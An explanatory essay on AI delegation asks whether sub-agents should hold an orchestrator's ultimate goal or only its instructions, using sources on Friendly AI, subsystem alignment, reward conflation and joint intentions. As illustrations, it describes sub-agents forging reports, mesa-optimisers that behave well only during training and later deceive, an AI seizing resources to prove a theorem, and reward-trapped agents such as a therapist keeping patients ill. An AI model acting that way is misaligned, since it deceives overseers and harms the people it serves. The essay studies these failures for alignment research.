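# Should sub-agents share an AI's ultimate goals or only follow its instructions?

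## Supergoals, subgoals and sub-agents

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of an objective. Agents often split large jobs and pass the pieces to other agents. An agent planning a trip, for instance, might have one agent look for flights and another compare hotels. The agent that divides the work is called the orchestrator, and each agent that receives a piece is a sub-agent. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) call this handover delegation. In their usage, the delegating agent not only splits the task but also transfers authority and responsibility, sets boundaries and makes its intent clear.

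Designers have to decide how much of that intent a sub-agent should take on. They can give it a narrow instruction, which is a task without the purpose behind it, or build it to hold the purpose as its own goal and treat the task as one way to achieve it. No single paper seems to have introduced this question. Parts of it appear in writing on "Friendly AI" from around 2000, in theoretical work on agents that build other agents, in machine learning research on hierarchies, and in recent papers on language-model agents. The Friendly AI writing supplied the terms "supergoal" and "subgoal."

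### Supergoals and subgoals

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a design document from the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), discusses how to build an AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. It defines a supergoal as a goal that has value in itself. A subgoal has value only because the agent predicts that reaching it will lead to something else the agent wants, so it loses that value if the prediction fails.

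Subgoals form chains. A commuter opens the car door to get into the car, gets into the car to drive to work, and drives to work to do a job that earns money. When one goal serves another, Yudkowsky calls the first the child goal and the second the parent goal. Driving to work is therefore a child of doing the job and a parent of getting into the car. The chain ends in a supergoal, which has no parent.

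In such a chain, a means gets its value from the end it leads to. *Creating Friendly AI* gives a numerical example. A mind rates a goal A at 23.75 and the absence of A at 8.94, so achieving A adds the difference, 14.81. An event E with an 83% chance of leading to A is then worth 83% of 14.81, or 12.29. If one of the outcomes A leads to becomes less desirable and the difference shrinks to 10.06, the value of E drops to 8.35, although E itself has not changed.

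The same idea fits in one line. The formula is a gloss on the example and does not appear in the document. For a goal A and a step B that may lead to it:

value of B = value of A × (chance of A with B − chance of A without B)

The worked example matches the formula if A cannot happen without E. The subtraction matters in other cases, because a step that doesn't change the chance of A has no value, no matter how often A follows it.

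A later essay by Yudkowsky, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), shows what happens when a subgoal stops leading to its supergoal. Someone who wants chocolate plans to drive to the supermarket, so they put their car keys in their pocket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, and they no longer have a reason to drive there or carry the keys. The essay's title uses the terms that are now more common, "terminal" for supergoals and "instrumental" for subgoals.

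A chain can also fail when every link in it looks sound. Suppose C normally leads to B, and B normally leads to A, but the particular cases of B that C brings about never lead to A. On Yudkowsky's account, B keeps its value in general, but C has none. An agent will miss this if it checks only whether C leads to B, and not whether the resulting B leads to A.

Yudkowsky describes subgoals as "cached intermediate states between decisions and supergoals", saved results that spare the agent a long calculation. With enough computing power, an agent could do without them and score every possible action directly by its expected effect on the supergoal, but no real system has that much. Even the chess computer Deep Blue, which relied on brute-force search, judged positions partly by counting pieces, though pieces matter in chess only as a means to winning.

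A subgoal's value derives from the goal it serves, but the agent does not have to recalculate that value every time it acts. A traveller who always leaves for the airport thirty minutes early will waste most of those half-hours. The habit still serves the goal of catching flights, because missing one is far worse than losing half an hour and nobody can list in advance everything that might cause a delay. Yudkowsky counts such rules of thumb as subgoals too, as long as their value comes only from the goals they serve.

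*Creating Friendly AI* uses these definitions to set a rule for programmers, who should never make one of their own subgoals a supergoal of the AI. The AI has one supergoal, Friendliness, and everything else it wants gets its value from that goal. Suppose the programmers want the AI to spend its time improving itself rather than helping whoever is nearest. Yudkowsky tells them to ask why they want this, rather than add self-improvement as a second supergoal with a larger weight. Their reason is that a more capable Friendly AI will do people more good later, and the AI should want to improve itself for the same reason, as a subgoal of Friendliness.

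In this design, the AI treats an order from its programmers as evidence. When they tell it to be curious, they are asserting that curiosity leads to discoveries, and that discoveries lead to something the AI already wants. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the AI initially gives the claim about curiosity a 10% chance of being true, then raises that to 99.9% after the programmers affirm it. Nearly all of the increase comes from the assumption that programmers will almost never affirm such a link when it is false (9 times in 90,000). Yudkowsky admits that he made up the numbers, and the design exists only on paper. It also concerns programmers and the AI they build, so applying it to an AI and its sub-agents would need a separate argument.

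Yudkowsky had put the distinction more bluntly the year before, in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* (September 2000). He was replying to someone in an online discussion who had asked whether a superior intelligence would simply get around whatever limited it. He wrote that past a certain level of intelligence "you can specify supergoals but not subgoals". On this view, people can tell such an AI what to do but not how to do it, and within its goals it does whatever it thinks will work. In the two-paragraph message, he gives no argument for this and does not say where the level lies. He may have meant that such an AI would find better means than any its makers could prescribe, or that it would disregard the means they prescribed. Below that level, specifying subgoals is ordinary practice. Tomašev and colleagues describe requests that range from detailed prescriptions to full autonomy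 over the sub-tasks.

### Tools, sub-agents and successors

Asking what a helper should want makes sense only if the helper can want something, at least in a thin sense. A sub-agent receives part of the work and chooses how to do it, while a tool does a fixed thing when an agent uses it. Tomašev and colleagues draw roughly this line when they contrast an orchestrator delegating to a sub-agent with one that passes a task to a specialist model "without any notable agency". They don't normally count jobs simple enough for a system subroutine as delegation.

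"Notable" is vague. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents more precisely, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve can, but it would not adapt if the pipe were widened, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. The floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips in the opposite direction to the one it chose. Going right gets it the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%, so it goes right. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1 and the mouse learns of the change, it goes left instead. This switch marks the mouse as an agent and shows that its goal is to get the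 cheese.

Kenton and colleagues do not count an installed thermostat as an agent, although Yudkowsky calls the thermostat the classic example of goal-oriented behaviour. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would go on switching it exactly as before. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues reason the same way about most systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), whose behaviour stops adapting once training ends. A language-model agent is probably closer to the human case, because someone can tell it in plain words that circumstances have changed, and it can make a different plan.

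A successor is a later or more capable agent that an agent builds or becomes, and that carries on its work. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. It treats making a successor as one way for an agent to improve on itself, alongside making tools and learning. It describes an odd balance of power, in which the initial agent holds all the power because it decides exactly what the successor will be, but the successor also holds all of it because it is far more intelligent. The paper compares this to royal succession.

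They also argue that building a successor with the same goals is not deeply different from keeping one's own goals the same over time. If the supergoal fails to carry over, the work changes direction. *Creating Friendly AI* also discusses successors, and says the AI values a future Friendly AI as a subgoal, for the Friendliness it will bring about. The case for sharing the supergoal is less clear with a sub-agent. It does part of the work while the originating agent, which delegated that part, stays in charge and keeps the whole goal in view, so perhaps only the originating agent needs to hold the goal.

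A subgoal becomes an end in itself when an agent creates a sub-agent to pursue only that subgoal. An agent that wants to save the world can spend a long time thinking about how to make money while still treating money as a means. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if it starts a sub-agent that only tries to make money, there are now two agents with different goals.

### An example: buying vaccine

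The following case is invented. It keeps the numbers small enough to check by hand.

A coordinating agent with $60,000 has the supergoal of getting as many children as possible vaccinated by the end of June. It instructs a buying sub-agent to get 10,000 doses of vaccine as cheaply as possible. Two suppliers make offers. Offer A is cheaper, but its vaccine needs freezers that the clinics lack, so most of it will spoil.

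| | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per dose | $4 | $6 |
| Cost of 10,000 doses | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Doses that stay usable | 2,000 | 9,500 |
| Cost per usable dose | $20.00 | $6.32 |

Suppose that each child needs one dose, there are more than enough children, no freezers can reach the clinics in time, and the buying agent knows all this. Then any difference in what it buys comes from its goal, not its information.

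A sub-agent that follows only the narrow instruction takes Offer A, because both offers supply 10,000 doses within the budget and A costs $20,000 less. If it follows the supergoal, it takes Offer B, and 7,500 more children get vaccinated. Even if the second supplier sold smaller lots on the same terms, the $20,000 saved with Offer A would buy only about 3,300 more doses, bringing the usable total to roughly 5,200, compared with 9,500 from Offer B.

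Applying the formula to each dose gives the same answer. Let one vaccinated child count as 1. A dose from Offer A raises the chance that a child gets vaccinated by 0.20, and a dose from Offer B raises it by 0.95. Ten thousand doses are therefore worth 2,000 from Offer A and 9,500 from Offer B, although they count equally under the instruction.

The coordinating agent had good reason to give this instruction and to value a low price as a subgoal. On a fixed budget, cheaper doses normally mean more doses, and more doses normally mean more vaccinated children. With Offer A, a step in the middle of this chain fails, as in Yudkowsky's example of C, B and A.

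The test from *Discovering Agents* shows how the two versions of the buyer differ. If the clinics are given freezers, so that all of Offer A's doses keep, a buyer that holds the supergoal switches from B to A, while a buyer with only the instruction keeps buying A. If the clinics have no freezers but the price of Offer B is cut to $3, the buyer with only the instruction switches to B. Both buyers adapt, so both are agents in the sense of Kenton and colleagues, but they adapt to different facts.

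Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility and contextuality among the characteristics of a delegated task, and both also matter for this errand. The purchase may be hard to undo, so a mistake can ruin the whole campaign. Contextuality is how much a task depends on facts about its surroundings. Buying the 10,000 doses depends on what is in the clinics' back rooms, though it looks like a job that anyone could do from a price list. Jobs that really need only a price list are the easiest to isolate and hand to a less trusted helper.

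The coordinating agent's designers can build the buyer in two ways. One buyer would get 10,000 doses as cheaply as possible because the coordinating agent told it to, whatever the doses are for. The other would want as many children as possible vaccinated by the end of June, and would treat the order for 10,000 cheap doses as the coordinating agent's best guess about how to achieve that. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, described human evolution in terms similar to the first design. He said, admitting the anthropomorphism, that evolution "instructed" people to do certain things without "telling us why".

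## Subgoals pursued as ends in themselves

The vaccine buyer that takes Offer A treats a low price as the purpose of the job, although the coordinating agent wanted it only as a means. Yudkowsky calls this kind of failure a "subgoal stomp", in which an agent pursues a subgoal in a way that undermines the supergoal it was meant to serve. The main reason to share a supergoal with a sub-agent is to prevent this.

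### Subgoal stomp

Yudkowsky describes an AI that someone asks to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. More computing power would help, so the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computer hardware, killing everyone. If the AI's supergoal is Friendliness, this plan makes no sense, since the proof has value only because a person asked for it and the plan kills that person.

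An AI that reasons correctly will never sacrifice its supergoal for a subgoal. Yudkowsky sees two obvious ways the reasoning can go wrong. In one, the AI doesn't look far enough ahead. It may not use enough computing power to notice that its plan violates people's rights, or it may not know enough about people to see why they would mind.

He thinks designers can manage this problem. The AI can use a crude check, such as counting the grams of matter a plan would affect, to identify which plans need more thought. He also expects such mistakes to become rarer as the AI becomes more intelligent, and expects harmless versions to appear in the laboratory before a catastrophic one does.

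Habit can cause a similar failure. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a programmer asks an AI for the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks. One day the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI, which has fallen into the habit of starting with "six", answers 6:13. Yudkowsky expects an AI that can foresee such habits to guard against them, because they make it worse at achieving its own goals.

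The other way is for the programmers to make the proof itself the AI's supergoal. They want the proof for a reason, but they give the AI the goal without the reason, which leaves out what Yudkowsky calls the "parent-goal context". That context includes the facts that somebody has to be alive to receive the answer and that nobody wants it badly enough to kill six billion people for it.

Yudkowsky's reassurances about the first kind of failure don't apply to this one. An AI that has the proof as its supergoal has made no mistake by its own standards, so it will have nothing to correct as it becomes more intelligent. It will only get better at acquiring hardware. Laboratory tests may not reveal the problem either, because an AI that can only work on the proof behaves the same whether it wants the proof for its own sake or for the person who asked for it.

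Yudkowsky thought it would take extraordinary stupidity to build a powerful AI with this as its only supergoal. But he found milder versions of the idea common among people who worried about controlling AIs and hoped that a fixed, unconditional goal would leave fewer loopholes. In his view, making a goal fixed and unconditional removes the information the AI would need to interpret it correctly. A sub-agent that pursues a narrow instruction for its own sake poses the same risk.

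### Doing the task or appearing to do it

*Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an essay published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website and the discussion forum LessWrong, examines the same problem inside a single agent. An agent has to split hard problems into parts, and if it gives the subsystems working on those parts their own goals, they may work against each other or against the whole agent. Subsystem alignment is the problem of preventing these conflicts.

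Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that builds houses. It shouldn't start a sub-agent that cares only about building stairs, because such a sub-agent has no reason to stop when the house has enough stairs. They want the sub-agent's goal to "point back" to the main one, so that it cares about stairs only in the context of houses. They also don't want the house-builder to contain a complete second house-builder, since a part has to be smaller than the whole to be useful.

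The essay also describes a less visible failure, in which a part aims at the signs that it is doing its job rather than at the job itself. The wider system relies on such signs, including reports and scores, because it usually can't observe the work directly. The signs may be easier to produce than the work. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent can get a subsystem to "do X" and not to "convince the wider system that I'm doing X", "without passing along the entire overarching ...".

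The vaccine errand shows why that condition matters. Suppose the coordinating agent checks the buyer's work by reading the invoice. A buyer that only wants to satisfy the coordinating agent can forge an invoice for 10,000 doses, but a forgery gains it nothing if it wants children vaccinated. Passing on the whole goal would therefore remove the motive to deceive, at least if the sub-agent really came to hold that goal. Demski and Garrabrant are looking for a solution that doesn't require passing on the whole goal, and the essay doesn't offer one.

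A deliberately simple design illustrates the danger. One part of an agent forms beliefs, and another part acts and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the belief-forming part, it can raise its score by corrupting the beliefs instead of changing the world.

The belief-forming part can also cause trouble. In the LessWrong comments, David Manheim described a self-driving car that hasn't learned whether hitting pedestrians at 35 miles an hour injures or kills them. A part that optimized only for accurate beliefs would have a reason to test this. Garrabrant described a more extreme case, in which the belief-forming part gains control of the world and destroys everything surprising in it, making its predictions more accurate. He called that scenario "pretty unrealistic".

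Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a design shouldn't depend on its parts staying equally powerful, and that an agent shouldn't count on outsmarting its own parts. They are more hopeful about subsystems that people design completely and subgoals that an AI hands out explicitly, which they say might not be very difficult for someone who already knows how to delegate goals reliably. That is a large condition, because reliable delegation is one of the open problems they survey.

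### A three-state example

Adding a small reward for useful steps along the way can ruin the result, even when an agent has the right supergoal. The extra reward seems harmless because people value those steps too. *Reward Learning*, Van Roy's Stanford lecture notes (2025), gives an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), which contains the proofs.

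The agent is always in one of three states, and at each step it collects the reward of the state it is in. The common state pays 0, the instrumental goal pays −1, and the terminal goal pays a large amount M. In the first two states the agent can either stay or move:

- Moving from the common state succeeds with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it is.
- Moving from the instrumental goal always takes it to the terminal goal.
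- From the terminal goal it always goes back to the common state.

The agent should maximise its average reward per step over the long run. If it always moves, it spends an average of 1/ε steps in the common state, then one step at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. A full round takes 1/ε + 2 steps and earns M − 1, so:

average reward = (M − 1) / (1/ε + 2)

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a round takes 17 steps and earns 19, or about 1.12 per step. Staying in the common state forever earns 0, and staying at the instrumental goal earns −1, the worst possible result.

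Suppose the designer makes one mistake and gives the instrumental goal a reward of +1 instead of −1. That is only a twentieth of M, the reward for the terminal goal. The table shows what happens for two values of ε.

| With M = 20 | ε = 1/15 | ε = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a round | 17 steps | 102 steps |
| True average reward for always moving | 1.12 | 0.19 |
| Mistaken average reward for always moving | 1.24 | 0.21 |
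| Mistaken average reward for staying at the instrumental goal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best policy under the mistaken rewards | always move | stay |
| True average reward of that policy | 1.12 | −1 |

When ε is 1/100, the agent reaches the instrumental goal and never leaves. It still values the terminal goal at the full 20, but if it went there, it would have to wait about 100 steps before it could collect anything again. The same mistake does no harm when ε is 1/15, the value both texts use for their diagrams.

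Comparing the two choices open to the agent at the instrumental goal gives the exact tipping point. If it leaves, it collects M once and is away for an average of 1/ε + 1 steps. If it stays for that long, it collects the mistaken reward, b, at every step. So it stays whenever:

b > M / (1/ε + 1)

For M = 20, the threshold is 1.25 when ε is 1/15 and about 0.20 when ε is 1/100. In the second case, rewarding the means 1% as much as the end is enough to change the best policy.

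Marklund and colleagues also define how far a set of rewards confuses means with ends. The definition uses the value of a state, which is the total reward above the long-run average that an agent can expect after starting there. With M = 20, ε = 1/15 and the common state set at 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 16.8 and the terminal goal about 18.9. The means is worth nearly as much as the end, because it leads straight there. Mistaken rewards have a "degree of conflation" β if, apart from a change of scale or a constant, they equal:

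(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

At β = 0 the rewards are correct, and at β = 1 the agent collects the value of each state as if it were a reward. With these numbers, the agent gets stuck when β is above about 0.13. The paper proves that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and ε small enough. A slight error may be harmless at other values of M and ε. For a β of 0.01, the proof uses an M above 90,000 and an ε below 1/300, although less extreme values may also be enough to trap the agent.

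*Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, helps explain the result. It points out that adding up the instrumental values of many events can count the same good twice. The 16.8 at the instrumental goal is mostly the terminal goal's reward, counted in advance. An agent that collects it at every step keeps receiving credit for an outcome it never produces.

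A system that learns from people's choices can learn this mistake even if its designers don't build it in. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Common methods of learning rewards from choices can't distinguish these cases because they assume that people judge each option only by the reward it contains. If people also consider what each option leads to, and compare single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward is the value of each state plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In the three-state problem with ε = 1/15, the trip is worth making only if M is above 1, and complete conflation traps the agent whenever M is above about 1.08.

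Experiments have produced similar behaviour. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on learned rewards climbed to the top rung and stayed there. (Marklund and colleagues credit the case to a 2018 paper by Ibarz and others, while Van Roy's notes credit a 2017 paper by Christiano and others.) In a 1998 study by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for getting closer to its destination, and it learned to circle the destination without arriving.

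Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment prone to this failure. The agent can rarely return to high-reward states, and it can return often to some state that is valuable only for what it leads to. They prove the result only for their three-state problem, and say their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

Even so, many delegated jobs seem to meet both conditions, because finishing a job ends the work on its subgoals. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an AI therapist that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder by having patients resist a compulsion for longer and longer periods. If its learned reward includes credit for each short period, that credit stops once the patient is cured. The therapist therefore scores higher on that reward if the patient keeps resisting for one minute at a time and never recovers.

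A narrow instruction to a sub-agent is the extreme case if it puts all the reward on the means and none on the end, because the sub-agent then stays at the means whatever M and ε are. Sharing the supergoal is not enough to prevent this if the subgoal keeps some weight of its own. The agent in the three-state problem has the supergoal at full weight and still gets trapped. This fits Yudkowsky's rule that every subgoal should get its value only from the supergoal. Rewards for subtasks in hierarchical learning raise the same difficulty.

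### Limits on time, actions and methods

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's essay that people pursue subgoals all day without disasters of this kind. When he writes a post, for example, he tries to make it good and rarely thinks about how it serves his wider goals, yet he doesn't recheck every word or pack as much information as possible into every sentence. Shah thought the essay assumed that sub-agents have long-term goals, and suggested that they could instead pursue subgoals for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or with only "normal" strategies.

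An observation in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* supports him. Yudkowsky writes there that he rarely sees people lose track of plans they devised themselves, and that they don't usually drive to the shop for chocolate when they know it's gone. But a sub-agent with a narrow instruction didn't devise the plan and may never have learned that the trip was for chocolate.

A time limit can reduce the loss in the three-state problem, although neither Shah nor the paper works through this case. Take M = 20, ε = 1/100 and the mistaken reward of +1, and suppose the agent starts at the instrumental goal with ten steps left. Its best plan is to wait there for nine steps and reach the terminal goal on the tenth. The true total is then 20 − 9 = 11, compared with at least 19 if it had moved at once. Without a limit, it would wait forever and the loss would be endless. With thirty steps, it waits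 for twenty-nine and the true total falls to −9. The limit helps only if it is short enough, and someone who knows the job's purpose has to set it. A sub-agent with no reward for reaching the terminal goal would wait until its time ran out.

Limits on actions and methods would prevent the Riemann disaster, because an AI that can only write mathematics, or that uses only mathematicians' normal methods, won't dismantle the solar system. All three of Shah's limits would also stop a stair-builder from filling a house with stairs, if the deadline was tight or the normal method was to follow a floor plan.

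None of Shah's limits stops the vaccine buyer. It makes one purchase, within the budget and before the deadline, from an ordinary supplier by ordinary means, and most of the vaccine still spoils. The limits keep a sub-agent from pursuing a subgoal too far, but they don't help when the subgoal was the wrong thing to pursue in this case. They also give only partial protection against false reports, since writing one takes little time and few permissions. A rule about normal methods would have to exclude false reports specifically.

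One of Shah's explanations for why he doesn't overdo his posts also favours sharing the goal. He suggests that he may judge new strategies, such as rechecking every word, by his overall goals and not only by the goal of writing a good post. He can do that because he has both goals himself. A sub-agent must either be given the wider goal or ask the originating agent whenever it considers a new strategy.

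### A special problem or an ordinary proxy problem

Another commenter on the essay, nostalgebraist, asked whether subsystem alignment was a new problem. Engineers constantly optimise proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they want, and know that a proxy can diverge from the real aim when they optimise it hard, a tendency called Goodhart's law. In nostalgebraist's experience of building machine-learning models, the damage was usually easy to limit without any advance in philosophy.

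The limit nostalgebraist had in mind was on the output. One of the models could only "show a subset of these things to the user". Nostalgebraist argued that little could go wrong even if a superhuman intelligence replaced that model, as long as its output stayed limited in this way. A subsystem is easier to contain like this than an AI that acts on the world directly, because the designer decides what the subsystem's output can influence.

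Manheim replied that the essay assumes the agent can't pass its full objective to the subsystem. If so, the subsystem's goal is incomplete, which is a problem however clever the subsystem is. He accepted that correcting estimates statistically is a good remedy for one type of proxy error, in which the best-scoring options turn out worse than their scores suggest, but it works only when someone has defined the real goal well. Mistakes about cause and effect remain until someone finds the right model, and an opponent that deliberately exploits the proxy is a much worse problem.

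Nostalgebraist was asking how much harm a subsystem can do, while Manheim was asking whether it can do its job. Limiting the vaccine buyer to two approved offers provides real protection, because it can't waste more than $60,000, but it can still choose the wrong offer. The basic error comes from an ordinary proxy problem, and a simple purchasing script could make it as easily as a superintelligence. Intelligence matters more when the sub-agent has a wide range of actions, because then it can find ways to satisfy the proxy that nobody thought to rule out.

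### Sub-agents that nobody intended

In all of these cases, an agent hands over a task on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant also describe how a sub-agent can appear without anyone deciding to create it. They credit the detailed account to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues.

Training a machine-learning system is a search through a very large number of possible programs for one that scores well. The program that the search finds may itself work by searching for actions that score well on some objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call the original search the base optimiser and a program of this kind a mesa-optimiser. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".)

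The program a base optimiser finds can have a different objective from the optimiser's own. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the base optimiser selects for making pizza, and the program it finds has the objectives of kneading dough and chopping ingredients. Pursuing these produces pizza in every case the search tests, so the search keeps the program. The new objective has to be easier to pursue than the original, or the program would only be repeating the same search. It therefore tends to be a good rule of thumb for achieving the original objective, a subgoal that the program pursues as an end in itself. This becomes a problem when conditions change after training and kneading dough no longer leads to pizza.

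A designer can avoid this by building parts that aren't agents. For example, a program can search through ways of making stairs without creating anything that cares about stairs. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this will always work, because a sufficiently powerful search may find programs that act as agents.

They also raise the possibility that a mesa-optimiser could realise it is in training, score well only so that the search keeps it, and follow its own objective later. This would be hard to detect by testing. To show why, they imagine someone who needs a program that prints only 1s, can't understand its code, and has to judge it by watching the output. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. The longest such wait among programs of a given length grows faster than any computable function of that length, so in the worst case no feasible amount of watching is enough.

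This argument is about worst cases and doesn't show how often training produces such programs. The essay's real-world example is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced animals that want many other things. Some of those animals came to understand evolution and now interfere with it. If training produces a sub-agent like this, its designers can't fix the problem by deciding to share their supergoal with it, because they never chose its goal.

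## What it means to share a goal

Designers who decide to share a supergoal with a sub-agent still have to settle what they are giving it. People use the phrase "sharing a goal" for at least five arrangements:

- The sub-agent holds a copy of the goal's content. The vaccine buyer wants as many children as possible vaccinated by the end of June.
- The sub-agent aims at whatever the originating agent wants, and learns what that is.
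- The sub-agent receives the same payoff as the originating agent, such as one point for each vaccinated child.
- The sub-agent knows the purpose of its task, but the purpose does not move it.
- The two agents hold a joint goal, and each knows that the other holds it.

All five might lead to the same purchase on an ordinary day. The differences appear when circumstances change or when the goal refers to the agent that holds it.

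### Goals that refer to their holder

Suppose Ann's goal is "I should have the coffee." If a designer copies that sentence into a robot, "I" refers to the robot, so the robot will compete with Ann for the last cup. If the designer gives the robot the goal "Ann should have the coffee" instead, it will help her get it.

Ann's goal works like a rule that takes an agent and an outcome and gives 1 if that agent has the coffee in that outcome, and 0 otherwise. If the designer copies the rule into the robot without specifying the agent, the robot's goal becomes having the coffee itself. For the robot to share Ann's goal, the designer has to specify Ann as the agent before copying the rule.

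*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) raises this problem for methods that infer a person's goals from behaviour. A robot can correctly learn from someone's morning routine that they want coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!"

The rivalry can stay hidden as long as there is enough for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes John Searle's example of people scattered around a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Each has an intention with the same wording, "I am running to the shelter", and nobody gets in anyone's way. If the shelter held only half of them, the same intentions would make them competitors. Similarly, testing Ann's robot with a full pot of coffee would not reveal the fault.

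The supergoal in the vaccine errand keeps its meaning when copied to a sub-agent because it doesn't mention the coordinating agent. If it were "My campaign should vaccinate the most children," a buyer given a word-for-word copy would have a reason to start its own campaign. Relative dates cause a similar problem. If the coordinating agent received a goal in June with the deadline "by the end of this month," a sub-agent that received the same words in July would aim for a different date.

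### Learning what the originating agent wants

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot one fixed objective, to maximise the human's reward, but the robot must learn what the human finds rewarding. They model this as a game in which both players receive the same reward and only the human knows the reward function.

In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person moves first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

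Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. If the person does this and the robot reads it as their best choice, the robot learns only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate becomes 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 to teach the robot, and what the robot makes is worth 4.1 more. Because the two share a goal, neither teaching nor learning has to be added as a separate one.

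A robot like this never has to hold Ann's goal as its own, and it can start work before anyone has spelled the goal out. It can also treat her corrections as information, which gives it a reason to defer to her. In the model, though, θ never changes, so if Ann stops liking coffee, the robot can only conclude that it had misread her all along.

### Receiving the same payoff

Designers can also give two agents equal payoffs that neither has to learn. This removes any conflict of interest, but the agents still have to work out how to cooperate.

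Suppose the vaccine can go to a northern or a southern depot, and the coordinating agent has to send its trucks before it can speak to the buyer. If the trucks and the vaccine go to the same depot, 9,500 children get vaccinated. Otherwise, none do. Both agents want the same thing and know it, but the goal doesn't favour either depot, so copying it from one agent to the other doesn't help them choose the same one. If each picks at random, they match half the time, for an average of 4,750 children. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the best pair of strategies as the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly beforehand, and leave the problem of coordinating to future work.

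Equal payoffs can also reward a proxy, such as the number of names in the clinics' register. They amount to a shared goal only when they depend on what happens to the children rather than on the register. The same problem arises when agents are trained with common payoffs.

### Knowing the purpose without caring about it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graduate student in the United States whose rocket research exists because the government wants to win the space race. The student teaches, publishes and pays the mortgage, and "couldn't care less about larger geopolitical issues". The government gets useful work from the student even though the student doesn't share its goal.

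A vaccine buyer could be like this. Telling it that the doses are for children in clinics without freezers would give it more information without changing its goal. It could use that information to work out which vaccine to buy if the order didn't say. But the order for 10,000 doses as cheaply as possible is clear, so this buyer takes Offer A, knowing that most of the doses will spoil.

### Joint goals

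*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following signs and rules, but they aren't doing anything together. A convoy behaves more like a single agent with a goal of its own.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows that matching individual goals are not enough to produce a convoy. In its example, driver A is to lead driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part and knows that the other does too. If A then realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he drops the goal as impossible, and nothing in his intention stops him from speeding off and leaving B puzzled. A may also drive on because he wrongly concludes that B now knows the way, for example when B pulls over with engine trouble.

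Their remedy builds on a definition for one agent. An agent has a persistent goal if it believes the goal is not yet achieved, wants it achieved, and keeps wanting this until it believes that the goal is achieved, is impossible, or has lost the reason behind it. For two agents, the definition uses mutual belief, meaning that each believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Two agents have a joint persistent goal when they mutually believe three things:

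- The goal is not yet achieved.
- Both of them want it achieved.
- Until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless, each is either pursuing it or, having privately found that it is achieved or impossible, trying to make this known to the other.

The last condition fixes the problem in the convoy example. Levesque and colleagues prove that an agent with a joint goal also has that goal individually, and that an agent that privately learns the status of the goal acquires a new commitment to tell its partner, so B has to signal before he stops to enjoy the scenery. They use the same result to explain why contracts normally have concrete deliverables, since a party to a contract has to show that it has done the work. The duty to tell applies to what the agent itself believes, so an agent that wants to look successful can't use it to justify reporting a success it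 doesn't believe in.

Milind Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes simulations in which team members lacked the duties that come with a joint goal. Programs flew teams of attack helicopters in a military training simulator, following coordination plans that the developers had written in advance. In one run, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its message. In another, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the team planned a detour around a threat that no longer existed. Tambe's system, STEAM, makes the team's goals explicit and gives every member these duties.

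He also argues that a single joint goal at the top is not enough, because members can choose paths that cancel each other out, as in the depot problem. STEAM therefore has the team agree on each step its members must carry out together. When one member works alone, the others only need to know that it still intends to do its part. On the vaccine errand, the two agents would have to agree on a depot, but the coordinating agent wouldn't need to know how the buyer negotiates.

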